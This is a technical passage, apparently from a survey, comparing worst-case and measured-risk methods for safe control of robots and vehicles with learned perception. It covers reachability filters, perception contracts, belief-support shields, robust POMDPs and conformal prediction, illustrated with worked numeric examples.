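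The second assumption limits the uncertainty. Whenever the filter intervenes, each state in $\bar{\mathcal X}$ must either lie near the boundary or be so far inside that no single action can take it out. The states that are not far inside must also fit into one convex group near the boundary. Whether the assumption holds depends on the latest image, so the machine has to check it while running.

When the filter intervenes, the true state is in $\Omega^*$, so some action $u^\dagger$ keeps it there, though that action is unknown. All the endangered states share a good direction, and the filter pushes as far in that direction as the control allows. This push cannot lower the value at the true state compared with $u^\dagger$, so the next state is also safe.

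The cyclist example shows what the first assumption excludes. The vehicle must dodge one way at L and the other way at R, so no direction works for both when the image allows either position. Slowing down is safe in either position, but it is a different kind of action, and the theorem considers only one control.

### Tests on a taxiway and against barrier functions

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 m to each side of the centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from 8-by-16-pixel images. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.021, which is about 5 of 255 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on when the filter was used from the same start. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, about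 a third of the 0.1 seconds between control actions.

For about 3 m of the run, the set of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter commanded a full right turn there, which was the safe direction for every state in the set. To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues sampled 100,000 trajectories that fit the images, and all of them stayed on the runway. The samples vary the aircraft's true position and the random disturbances, while the filter's commands stay the same. They are a good check on the reasoning about hidden states, but they cover only one attacked run.

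In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks while an attacker altered the readings. The standard reachability filter failed in some runs, but GUARDIAN kept all the sampled runs safe. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the readings were more sensitive to tampering in some areas, and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the edge there.

A third test compared GUARDIAN with filters based on *control barrier functions*. These functions are positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter allows only actions that keep the function's value from falling too fast. The test system has one coordinate that must stay between −1 and 1. An error of 0.1 in the sensor reading shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near −1 but by only 0.02 near 1.

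| Filter | Sensor error up to 0.1 | Sensor error up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **GUARDIAN** | safe, cautious mainly at the lower edge | safe |
| **Robust barrier function** | equally cautious at both edges | guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| **Adaptive robust barrier function** | leaves the safe set at the lower edge | guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| **Measurement-robust barrier function** | more cautious than GUARDIAN | no valid function exists |

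The enlarged set in the second column includes states the designer had declared unsafe. Above a certain estimation error, no measurement-robust barrier function exists, and the filter's optimisation failed during the run. Rober and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of these methods did not have attacks in mind. The example also favours GUARDIAN, because a system on a line can move in only two directions, and the safe one is obvious unless the uncertainty reaches both edges.

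We can work out that last condition exactly here. One step lasts 0.01 seconds, the control is at most 1 and the disturbance at most 0.01, so the system moves at most 0.0101 per step. States between −0.9899 and 0.9899 therefore cannot leave the safe set in one step. GUARDIAN works unless $\bar{\mathcal X}$ extends beyond both of these points, so the uncertainty can be nearly as wide as the safe set.

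### Perception contracts

GUARDIAN takes the bound $e$ on the network's error as given and proves everything else from it. A *perception contract* generalises this division of the work. Let $R$ be a set of safe states, $h(x,e')$ the module's report in state $x$ and environment $e'$ (lighting or weather, for instance), $g$ the controller and $f$ the dynamics. A contract $M$ assigns to each true state a set of permitted reports. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* defines it, $M$ must meet two conditions:

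- *Conformance:* for every state $x$ in $R$ and every environment considered, the report $h(x,e')$ is in $M(x)$.
- *Correctness:* for every state $x$ in $R$ and every report $y$ in $M(x)$, the next state $f(x,g(y))$ is in $R$.

Together, conformance and correctness imply safety. If the system is in $R$, conformance guarantees that the report is in $M(x)$, and correctness then guarantees that the next state is in $R$. A system that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it.

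The network appears only in the first condition, and the controller and dynamics appear only in the second. A control engineer can therefore prove correctness without looking at images, and the team that trains the network can work on conformance without knowing how the vehicle brakes. After retraining, the team has to redo only the conformance work.

For example, a car must stay within 1 m of the lane centre. When it is $p$ metres off centre and the module reports $y$, the controller moves it to $p - y/2$. The new position must lie between −1 and 1, so the loosest contract allows reports from $2p - 2$ to $2p + 2$.

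| True position | Reports the contract allows |
|---|---|
| 1 m left (−1) | −4 to 0 |
| centre (0) | −2 to 2 |
| 1 m right (1) | 0 to 4 |

The module may be wrong by 2 m in either direction in the centre, but at the edges it must not report the wrong side of the lane. A single error limit for all positions could be no higher than 1 m, so it would reject a module that errs by 1.5 m in the centre and 0.5 m at the edges, even though the car is safe with that module. The weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues also allows harmless errors, but it describes whole sequences of outputs.

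*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the method to vision-based landing, explains that the contract can be written from a very rough overestimate of the states the system reaches. That contract can still prove a much stronger requirement, so the definition need not be circular, even though the contract is then used to prove which states the system reaches.

A running controller cannot look up $M(x)$ without knowing $x$, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* inverts the contract. Given a report $y$, it finds all the states for which the contract permits $y$, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of those in $R$ were the true state. In the lane example, a report of 1 m leaves positions from −0.5 m to the right-hand edge as candidates. The method needs a ranking of states by risk in which any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky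 state. This requirement resembles GUARDIAN's first assumption, and the cyclist example violates both because neither L nor R is the riskier position.

The paper tested the method on cruise control in a driving simulator. With accurate perception, all 54 scenarios ended safely, but with the learned modules 45 did not. The correction made 33 of those safe and lengthened the successful runs by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the real module broke the conformance condition, so the theorem did not apply.

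### Which belief supports are winning

Reachability methods work with margins in continuous space. Computer scientists have developed a similar guarantee for systems with finitely many states, and it fits view one's beliefs more directly. It uses only the *belief support*, the set of states that the belief gives nonzero probability.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, studied such systems as one-sided games. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the set $B$ of possible states becomes

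$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in B \text{ under } a, \text{ and } s' \text{ produces } o \,\}.$$

The belief update of view one needed an assumption about the opponent's probabilities. This update needs only a list of possible moves.

A policy is *winning* from a belief if it has probability 0 of ever reaching a bad state and probability 1 of eventually reaching a goal. This is called *almost-sure winning* because runs that never reach the goal may exist, as long as their total probability is zero. Junges and colleagues use the fact that a policy that is winning from one belief is winning from every belief with the same support. If a policy can reach a bad state from one of these beliefs, some path leads there from a state in the support. The other beliefs also give that state a positive probability, so the policy can reach the bad state from them too. The same argument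 applies if the policy has a positive probability of never reaching the goal.

The winning supports therefore depend only on which transitions are possible and which states produce which observation, not on the sizes of the probabilities or on any reward weights.

A *shield* filters actions, allowing one only if every belief support that could follow is winning. In the cyclist example, being hit is the bad event and getting past is the goal.

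| Belief support | Actions that the shield allows |
|---|---|
| L only | slow down, dodge for L |
| R only | slow down, dodge for R |
| L and R | slow down |

When the vehicle knows that the cyclist is at L, the shield allows both slowing down, with a penalty of 60, and dodging, with a penalty of 20, so an optimiser can pick the dodge and keep the safety guarantee. When both positions are possible, the shield allows only slowing down, even if the cyclist is at L with probability 0.999 and dodging for L would have an average penalty of 20.1. Supporters of shields reply that the 0.999 comes from a model of the cyclist's behaviour, and they did not want to rely on such a model.

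Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because ruling out states does not make a safe strategy unsafe. However, the union of two winning supports may not be winning. If slowing down were impossible, L alone and R alone would still be winning, but the support containing both would not, because no single action is safe in both.

A winning policy may also need memory. Junges and colleagues describe a small maze in which three cells look alike. A robot that starts in one of the outer two has to go north first and later go south from the middle one, and no rule that uses only the current observation can do both.

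Randomising can also help, but only with reaching the goal. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues, the opponent secretly picks one of two states and the controller must guess which. If the controller's guesses follow a fixed sequence, an opponent who knows the sequence can make every guess wrong. If the controller tosses a coin, each guess has a 50 percent chance of being right whatever the opponent does. The chance of ten failures in a row is then about 0.1 percent, and the controller eventually succeeds with probability 1. For pure safety, Chatterjee and colleagues note that sure and almost-sure winning coincide, meaning that a controller that can stay safe with probability 1 can also stay safe with certainty. If a randomised policy has no chance of reaching a bad state, then a fixed policy that always picks one of the actions the randomised policy might have taken cannot reach one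 either.

Carr and colleagues used shields to train agents in six small grid worlds, such as a maze with hidden traps and a room with a faster robot to avoid. For one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, they counted how many of 5,000 episodes had a safety violation, averaged over the six worlds.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **No shield** | 3,153 | 1,023 |
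| **Shield throughout** | 0 | 0 |
| **Shield removed suddenly** | 1,867 | 502 |
| **Shield removed gradually** | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the shield's model matched the simulator. They confirm that the software works but give no evidence about how the shield performs when its model is wrong. The last row, where the guarantee no longer applied, is an empirical finding that the agents had largely learned to avoid danger by themselves.

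The shield also made learning faster in most of these worlds. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, but with the shield it reached the exit after about 47. The exception was the room with the faster robot, where an agent moving at random reached the goal in 8 percent of episodes with the shield and about 1 percent without it. There the shield mostly blocked collisions that were already very unlikely, and it had little effect on the agent's reward.

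The shield's model has to list the possible transitions. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the list can include transitions that never occur, which makes the shield more cautious but not unsafe. If it leaves out a real one, such as walking speed at the crossing, the guarantee no longer holds. If the requirement is to reach a goal almost surely, the list must be exact, because a transition that exists only in the model could be the machine's only route to the goal.

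A shield that only guards against bad states can also lead the machine into a position where the shield forbids every action. Carr and colleagues avoid this by including a goal, so that dead ends do not count as winning. The machine then reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action from time to time, but the guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps.

### What the guarantee costs

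A safe set can be empty, or exclude ordinary situations. For example, a vehicle is travelling at 18 km/h with a pedestrian 5 m ahead and 3 m to the side. At the crossing model's speed of 4.5 m/s, the pedestrian can be in the vehicle's path after 0.56 seconds. Even if the vehicle brakes at once, it is then 2.7 m away and still moving at 3.3 m/s, so it cannot stop outside the crash zone. This state is therefore outside the safe set, although such encounters are common on city streets. A vehicle with a filter would have to slow down long before it passed anyone, unless its designer assumed less extreme pedestrian behaviour.

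Once the system is outside the safe set, the guarantee does not help choose between bad options. The reachability value still ranks actions by their worst margin, but a margin in metres does not distinguish a gentle bump from a fatal impact. A shield cannot rank actions from a losing support, because they all fail its test.

The second drawback is the amount of computation. Reachability solvers usually store the value on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the state at the crossing has five. Weekly and Bayen have made the calculation fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving. On a single graphics card, their solver handles a pursuit problem in three dimensions 112 times a second, and one in four dimensions 61 times a second with 31 grid points per dimension. With 51 points per dimension, the four-dimensional problem has 6.8 million cells and takes 0.22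 seconds, about seven times too long for a controller that runs 30 times a second. The same resolution in six dimensions would need 17.6 billion values, or about 70 gigabytes, which is more than the 20 gigabytes on their card.

Engineers can sometimes split a system into smaller parts, and Bansal and colleagues describe exact results obtained this way for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. Others avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate the value function, but Weekly and Bayen note that the result is harder to certify. Even the grid values are approximations. In Weekly and Bayen's four-dimensional tests, switching from double to single precision changed the classification of up to 0.1 percent of the cells, so they recommend treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

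The computation needed for a shield can also grow exponentially, because $n$ states can form up to $2^n - 1$ belief supports, or about a trillion for 40 states. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that almost-sure safety and reachability can always be decided in exponential time, but *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes that questions about exact probabilities remain undecidable in general, even for policies with finite memory. Junges and colleagues reduce the computation in practice by using a logic solver to search for simple winning policies and storing only the largest winning supports, and they report success on models with billions of supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds a shield from smaller ones that each limit the size of the support.

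Belief supports are also sufficient only for some goals. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) proves that for goals about long-run average reward, a winning policy may exist even when no policy that remembers only the set of possible states wins. For example, a policy that guarantees a limit on average fuel use may need more memory than a shield against collisions.

Finally, some parts of the proof, such as GUARDIAN's second assumption, can be checked only while the system is running. A strong attack or an unfamiliar image can widen the set of possible states until it reaches both edges of the runway. The check then fails, and the guarantee lapses when the aircraft's position is most uncertain.

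## View four: measure the risk, because the worst case overstates it

The guarantees of the first three views hold even if a pedestrian wants to be hit, an attacker alters the image, or the wind always blows the wrong way. Real pedestrians try not to be hit, so supporters of a fourth view argue that a worst-case policy gives up performance in every encounter to protect against behaviour that almost never occurs. They would measure how often the network errs and how people behave, then choose a policy whose average loss or probability of harm is acceptable.

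### A robot that cannot move

A robot that plans for everything people might do can be left with no way forward. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, and Trautman and Krause's paper on crowd navigation, *Unfreezing the robot*, is named after it.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor 4 m wide at 1 m/s, and a person who can walk at 1.5 m/s is 5 m ahead in the middle. After 2.5 seconds the robot is 2.5 m into the corridor. Even if it keeps to the wall, it is 3.2 m from where the person started, and the person could have walked 3.75 m, far enough to reach it. No route past the person is safe against every movement the person could make, so a robot that will only take such a route stays where it is. In practice the person moves half a metre aside and both carry on.

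*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing partly to cautious predictions that together block every path. Predicting each person's path more accurately does not solve the problem. Even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly might find no gap wide enough in a dense crowd, because gaps open only when people make way. The paper concludes that the robot needs a model of how it and the people around it jointly avoid each other. Such a model is the opposite of the opponent in view one, which never makes way.

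Some navigation methods reduce freezing without a worst-case guarantee. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, works out the zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steers around it. The paper reports that, in challenging indoor scenarios, the robot froze over 80 percent less than with earlier methods and had success rates up to 50 percent higher. It does not compare the method with a worst-case policy, so the results show that freezing is avoidable but not how much a guarantee would reduce performance.

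### The measured cost of caution

Few recent studies measure how much performance is lost by planning for the worst case. In the clearest example, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a quadcopter flying towards a goal among five others while staying outside a safety radius around each one's predicted path. With a radius of 8 m, the largest they allowed, its reward for progress was about 1.6. Once recorded flights had justified a radius of about 1 m, the reward was about 2.68. The widest margin therefore reduced the reward by about 40 percent. No collisions occurred at any radius, so the wider margin prevented none in these runs.

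Two features of the experiment favour the smaller radius. The experimenters set the 8 m limit themselves, at about 70 times the distance at which they counted a collision, rather than deriving it from a worst-case game. The other quadcopters had also learned to avoid collisions with everyone. Caution can reduce performance much less when the margin fits the hazard. For example, the perception correction for cruise control described under view three lengthened successful runs by only 2.8 percent.

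### A hostile cyclist and an informed one

Unlike a real road user, the opponent in view one is hostile and knows everything. The cyclist example shows how much each difference contributes to the overstatement. For the network that merges L and R, let $h$ be the probability that the cyclist makes the swerve that hits. The expected loss is $100h$ for going on, 60 for slowing down, and $20 + 50h$ for dodging for one side, because half the dodges are for the wrong side.

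| Chance of the swerve that hits | Go on | Slow down | Dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| **50%** | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| **10%** | 10 | 60 | 25 |

The lowest costs in the first two rows are 60 for a hostile cyclist who knows the position and 45 for one who does not, as in view one. The cyclist's knowledge therefore accounts for 15 of the 60.

A cyclist who makes the harmful swerve only one time in ten must also know the position, because steering clear of a vehicle requires knowing where it is. The lowest cost is then 10. So full knowledge is a fairly realistic assumption about people on the road, who usually know their own position better than the vehicle does. The worst case overstates the risk mainly by assuming that they use this knowledge to cause a collision, when they mostly use it to stay out of the way.

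Only a vehicle that goes on can keep its loss to 10, and it loses 100 if the cyclist turns out to be hostile.

### Who sees what, and who moves first

A *robust POMDP* lies between a POMDP, which needs exact probabilities, and a game against a free opponent. It gives a range for each uncertain probability and lets a second player, which the literature calls *nature*, pick the values that are worst for the machine. Its optimal value over $K$ steps is

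$$V^* = \sup_{\pi} \inf_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} r_t\Big],$$

where π is the machine's policy and θ is nature's rule for choosing the probabilities. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, show that this formula is incomplete until the modeller specifies what nature observes, when it must commit to a value and who moves first.

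In the simplest example, the machine chooses action a or b. Action a yields 300 with probability $p$, and b yields 300 with probability $1-p$. Nature picks $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

- If nature sees the action first, it sets $p$ to 0.1 after a and to 0.9 after b. The machine's expected reward is 30 either way.
- If nature has to pick $p$ first and the machine does not see it, the machine can toss a fair coin between a and b. Its expected reward is then 150 for every $p$.

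Changing the order of play multiplies the value by five, even though the state is fully observable in this example. Bovy and colleagues treat simultaneous moves as equivalent to nature moving first, so the 150 corresponds to view one's convention. The reachability games of view three let the disturbance respond to the control, so they correspond to the 30. A designer who scores policies by expected reward and gives the opponent the second move may therefore greatly understate the reward the machine can secure.

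The timing of commitment matters in a second example. The machine receives a white or a black signal, each with probability 1/2, and then chooses a or b. Nature picks $p$ and $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Signal | Situation | a pays | b pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | first type (90%) | 200 with probability $p$ | 100 with probability $1-p$ |
| **White** | second type (10%) | 100 with probability $1-q$ | 200 with probability $q$ |
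| **Black** | second type (always) | 100 with probability $1-q$ | 200 with probability $q$ |

If nature must fix both numbers at the start, its best choice is 1/3 for each, and the value is 66⅔. If it can choose again after seeing the signal, it keeps $q$ at 1/3 after black but lowers it to 0.1 after white, where the machine relies more on action b. The value falls to 65½. Choosing late helps nature only if it sees the signal. Otherwise it must use the same $q$ for both colours, and the value returns to 66⅔.

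Bovy and colleagues illustrate the choice with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so the analysis should hold that probability constant. Wind changes from hour to hour, so its effect should be allowed to vary. For a perception network, a scratched lens is like the dented blade, and passing glare is like the wind. Treating the scratch as if it could change at every step makes the analysis more pessimistic than necessary.

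Published algorithms do not always match the problem they are meant to solve. Of the six that Bovy and colleagues classify, four let nature change its choice at every step and move second, while the other two make it commit at the start and move first. One of the four is meant for a problem with a single fixed but unknown model, yet its method lets the model change. Bovy and colleagues also prove that an optimal value exists for any finite number of steps, but it is still unknown whether the corresponding equilibrium exists for endless discounted games, the kind that Yan and colleagues solve.

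### Error rates as transition probabilities

Engineers who have test data can go further and replace the opponent's choice of percept with a measured frequency. Suppose a network that separates L from R gives the wrong label in a fraction $e$ of cases, and the cyclist still always makes the swerve that hits. Dodging for the labelled side costs 20 if the label is right and 120 if it is wrong, so trusting the network costs

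$$20(1-e) + 120e = 20 + 100e.$$

At an error rate of 5 percent, this is 25. Slowing down costs 60, so it is better only if the network is wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

For a system that acts many times, the measured rates become part of a Markov chain. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for the taxiing aeroplane of view two and its network TaxiNet. They sorted 11,108 test images by true state and counted the network's outputs in a *confusion matrix* $C$. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability that the network outputs $s'$ in state $s$:

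$$\alpha(s,s') = \frac{C[s,s']}{\sum_{s''} C[s,s'']}.$$

A random draw with these probabilities then replaces the camera and the network. The size of the network no longer matters, and PRISM, a program that analyses Markov chains, can calculate the probability that the plane ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The counts for the heading are:

| True heading | Output "left" | Output "straight" | Output "right" |
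|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| **Straight** | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| **Right** | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

In a model with five strips of taxiway, the published rates imply that the controller wrongly turns right at the first step with probability 0.27, mostly because the network reports a heading to the left. A second right turn, which exceeds the heading limit, then has probability 0.037, so the plane exceeds the limit within two commands in about 1 percent of runs. Two left turns in a row contribute almost nothing, because the network classifies a heading to the left far more reliably. An engineer can use these probabilities, unlike a worst-case value, to see where more training images would help.

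Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on the network's internal activity. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The heading is correct for 76 percent of the images that pass and, by subtraction, for 42 percent of those that fail. The check lowers the probability of exceeding the heading limit within two commands from about 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

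These figures assume that errors are independent from one step to the next, but successive images from a moving camera look much alike. Suppose a car crashes only after two missed detections in a row, and the network misses 5 percent of the time. The crash probability is 0.25 percent if the errors are independent, but close to 5 percent if the cause of the first miss is still there in the next image. Păsăreanu and colleagues state the related assumptions that the test images represent the images in operation and that their distribution does not change.

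The rates are also estimates. The network never classified a left heading as "right" in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of up to 0.14 percent is consistent with that count at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues left out such unobserved errors when computing confidence intervals for the whole system. PRISM analysed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but the interval calculation could not get past four steps in two hours.

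Their analysis takes the controller as given, whereas the earlier DeepDECS method of Calinescu and colleagues uses the same kind of model to choose one. According to *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), DeepDECS measures the network's uncertainty with a confusion matrix and uses probabilistic model checking to find a controller that meets the specification. In the cyclist example, such a method would choose to dodge at an error rate of 5 percent and to slow down at 45 percent. The 2025 paper extends DeepDECS so that the system synthesises a new controller during operation when the network changes.

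An average error rate can hide conditions in which errors are much more common. Suppose the cyclist network errs in 2 percent of cases by day and 45 percent at dusk, and 7 percent of encounters happen at dusk. The overall rate is 5 percent, so a planner that uses it always relies on the label and incurs a loss of 65 for a cyclist at dusk. With separate rates, the planner slows down at dusk, which reduces the loss there to 60. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a separate Markov chain for each environmental condition, which exposes such differences if the condition is recorded.

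### Conformal prediction

A confusion matrix needs a short list of states. *Conformal prediction* works with continuous paths and turns a predictor's past errors into a margin that covers the next error with a chosen probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the standard procedure for a vehicle near a pedestrian:

1. A predictor gives the pedestrian's expected path $\hat y_0, \dots, \hat y_T$.
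2. The engineers record $N$ real paths that played no part in training the predictor, and give each one a score, its largest distance from the prediction: $s_i = \max_t \lVert \hat y_t - y_t^{(i)} \rVert$.
3. They sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the radius $r$, with
$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$
where α is the acceptable probability of a miss.
4. The vehicle keeps its usual safety distance plus $r$ from the predicted path.

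With 99 recorded pedestrians and α = 0.1, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7 m, the vehicle keeps an extra 0.7 m away, and the next pedestrian has at least a 90 percent chance of staying within 0.7 m of the predicted path.

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the $N$ recorded scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(N+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on how good the predictor is or how fast people can walk, though a poor predictor produces a large radius.

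If $k$ is greater than $N$, no recorded score is large enough and the radius is infinite. A finite radius needs at least nine recordings for a miss rate of 10 percent and at least 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. The guarantee also holds only on average over encounters, so a radius that covers 90 percent of pedestrians might fail for most children if children are a small part of the data.

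The score in step 2 covers the whole path at once. A designer who instead accepts a 5 percent miss rate at each step can guarantee only that the chance of at least one miss in ten steps is at most 50 percent.

The same idea applies to labels. A conformal classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and a shield like those in view three can allow only the actions that are safe for every label in the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this, and points out that several confusion-matrix and assumption-based methods do not guarantee coverage for a finite sample.

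### When the pedestrian reacts to the vehicle

Using the radius $r$ undermines the exchangeability assumption that justified it. When the vehicle plans its path around $r$, pedestrians respond to the new path, and their behaviour no longer comes from the distribution that produced the recordings. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that data about people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with encounters in which the car accelerates. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this *endogenous distribution shift* because the vehicle's own policy causes it.

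Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, who steps away as the car comes near. The predictor ignored this reaction. They aimed for 90 percent coverage and recorded 1,000 runs after each policy change. When they set each new radius from the latest data without correction, coverage (the share of paths within the radius) dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy settled. When they kept the first radius throughout, coverage also fell to nearly zero. These figures are for coverage, not crashes, and a pedestrian who leaves the predicted path that way may be safer for it. But the coverage guarantee no longer held, and it would also have failed if people had stepped towards the car.

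Their correction adds a term for the next policy change. If $q_j$ is the radius that fits the data from round $j$ and $\pi_j$ is the plan used in it, the next radius is

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta_T \lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$

where $\beta_T$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can change for each unit of change in the plan. The new plan depends on the new radius, so both sides contain an unknown. If κ is the most that the required radius can change per metre of change in the radius used, and κ is below 1, a safe solution when the radius is shrinking is

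$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

In the quadcopter test, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 m and the first round of data supported a radius of 1.31 m. The formula gives 3.82 m for the second round, so the vehicle reduces its margin gradually as evidence comes in. With this correction, coverage stayed at or above 90 percent in both simulations. The radius eventually settled in the quadcopter test, but the proof that it will do so requires κ below 1/3 and therefore does not cover that test.

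The correction brings back a worst-case assumption, because $\beta_T$ is a limit on how strongly any pedestrian can react. It also requires that small changes in the car's plan have small effects. But a person deciding whether to cross may go if the car approaches at 25 km/h and wait if it approaches at 26, and no moderate $\beta_T$ exists for such a person.

Other methods weaken the guarantee or require different data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several. Iterative recalibration can reach a policy whose radius fits the behaviour it causes, but the coverage guarantee then applies only to the final policy, not to the intermediate ones. Online adaptation controls the long-run average rate of misses, so it allows a month with many misses if later months have fewer.

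*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the recorded data to account for how the machine's choice of policy changes the encounters it has. For example, if fast approaches make up 10 percent of the recordings but 50 percent of encounters under the new policy, each recording of a fast approach counts five times. Reweighting cannot help if the old policy never approached anyone fast, because there are no recordings of fast approaches to reweight.

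### Errors that an opponent can find

Supporters of worst-case planning reply that these rates describe past data. An error rate of 5 percent is the share of mistakes among the cyclists in the test data, but the hostile cyclist of view one can ride to a position where the network errs. The cost of trusting the label is then 120 instead of 25. Conformal prediction also fails against this cyclist, because the cyclist's path is not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

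How much this matters depends on how many such cyclists there are. Suppose a fraction $f$ of them end up where the label is wrong, either because they chose to be there or because low sun causes the error, and the rest resemble the test data. The expected loss from trusting the network is then $25(1-f) + 120f$, or $25 + 95f$. This stays below 60 until $f$ reaches about 37 percent, far more than ordinary traffic is likely to contain. For a delivery robot that might bump into someone at walking pace, measured risk is a better guide than the worst case.

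When a collision is much worse than a delay, slowing down becomes the better policy at a much lower error rate. If a hit costs 10,000 instead of 100 and the other costs stay the same, trusting the network costs $20 + 10{,}000e$, and slowing down is better once $e$ exceeds 0.4 percent. Showing at 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.4 percent takes about 750 correct labels in a row, all from conditions like those on the road. If a hit costs a million, the threshold is 0.004 percent, and showing that the rate is below it takes about 75,000 correct labels in a row. If the network errs in 0.1 percent of ordinary cases and a hit costs 10,000, slowing down becomes better when only three cyclists in a thousand are at the wrong positions.

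## Is the best worst-case policy a safe policy?

Raising the penalty for a hit makes the vehicle in the cyclist example slow down sooner, but does not by itself make its policy safe. Yan and colleagues' solver returns a policy and a lower bound on its expected discounted reward, while people who share a road with the vehicle want to know how likely it is to crash. The bound on reward implies something about crashes, but very little at the crossing.

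### Four claims about one policy

Four different claims can be true of a policy:

- *Optimality:* no other policy guarantees a higher expected discounted reward.
- *Reward guarantee:* the expected discounted reward is at least $v$ against every opponent.
- *Risk limit:* the probability of ever crashing is at most $p$ against every opponent.
- *No crashes:* no opponent and no random draw can produce a run that contains a crash.

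Suppose first that the reward depends only on crashes, as at the crossing, where each step in the crash zone gives a reward of −200 and the discount factor can be 0.7. A policy that never crashes then satisfies the other three claims, because its risk and expected reward are both 0 and no policy can have a higher expected reward. Limiting the risk to $p$ also guarantees a minimum expected reward. A run with a crash loses at most 200/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 667 and a run without one loses nothing, so the expected reward is at least −667$p$.

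If the game starts from finitely many states, a policy with a risk of exactly zero can never crash, because some opponent would give any possible crash a positive probability. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) also states this equivalence between zero risk and the impossibility of a crash, which appeared in view three. But if the pedestrian's starting position comes from a continuous range, a policy could crash from one exact position and still have a risk of zero.

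Most of the reverse implications fail.

| The policy satisfies | It need not satisfy | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimality** | any risk limit below 100% | every policy ends in a crash, and the best one crashes latest |
| **Reward guarantee of −10** | any risk limit below 100% | the vehicle always crashes once, at step 9, at a discounted cost of 8.1 |
| **Risk limit of 5%** | no crashes | the policy from the braking table keeps its speed one time in 21 |
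| **Risk limit of 5%** | optimality | another policy never crashes |

The exception is a reward guarantee of exactly 0, which rules out crashes because any possible crash would make the expected reward negative against some opponent. So if a crash-free policy exists and the reward counts only crashes, an exactly optimal policy never crashes. But solvers compute policies that are only approximately optimal. At a discount factor of 0.7, an error of 1 allows a policy that is certain to crash at step 15, because that crash lowers the discounted reward by only 0.95.

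Designers usually reward progress as well as safety, so an optimal vehicle may crash even though a safe policy exists. Staying parked, for example, avoids crashes but is far from optimal.

### A late crash is a cheap crash

Suppose a vehicle can take a detour that is certainly safe, for an immediate penalty of 6, or carry on and certainly crash at step 10, for a penalty of 200. With a discount factor of 0.7, the crash penalty is worth only 200 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 5.65 now, so the optimal policy is to crash. A step at the crossing lasts about 0.3 seconds, so the crash is about three seconds away. The example has no opponent and no uncertainty, and crashing is optimal only because of the discount.

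In general, a crash with penalty $C$ at step $k$ is cheaper than paying $c$ now when

$$k > \frac{\ln(C/c)}{\ln(1/\beta)}.$$

| Discount factor | Crash penalty | First step at which crashing is cheaper than paying 6 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 10 | 3 s |
| 0.7 | 2,000 | 17 | 5 s |
| 0.8 | 200 | 16 | 5 s |
| 0.99 | 200 | 349 | 105 s |

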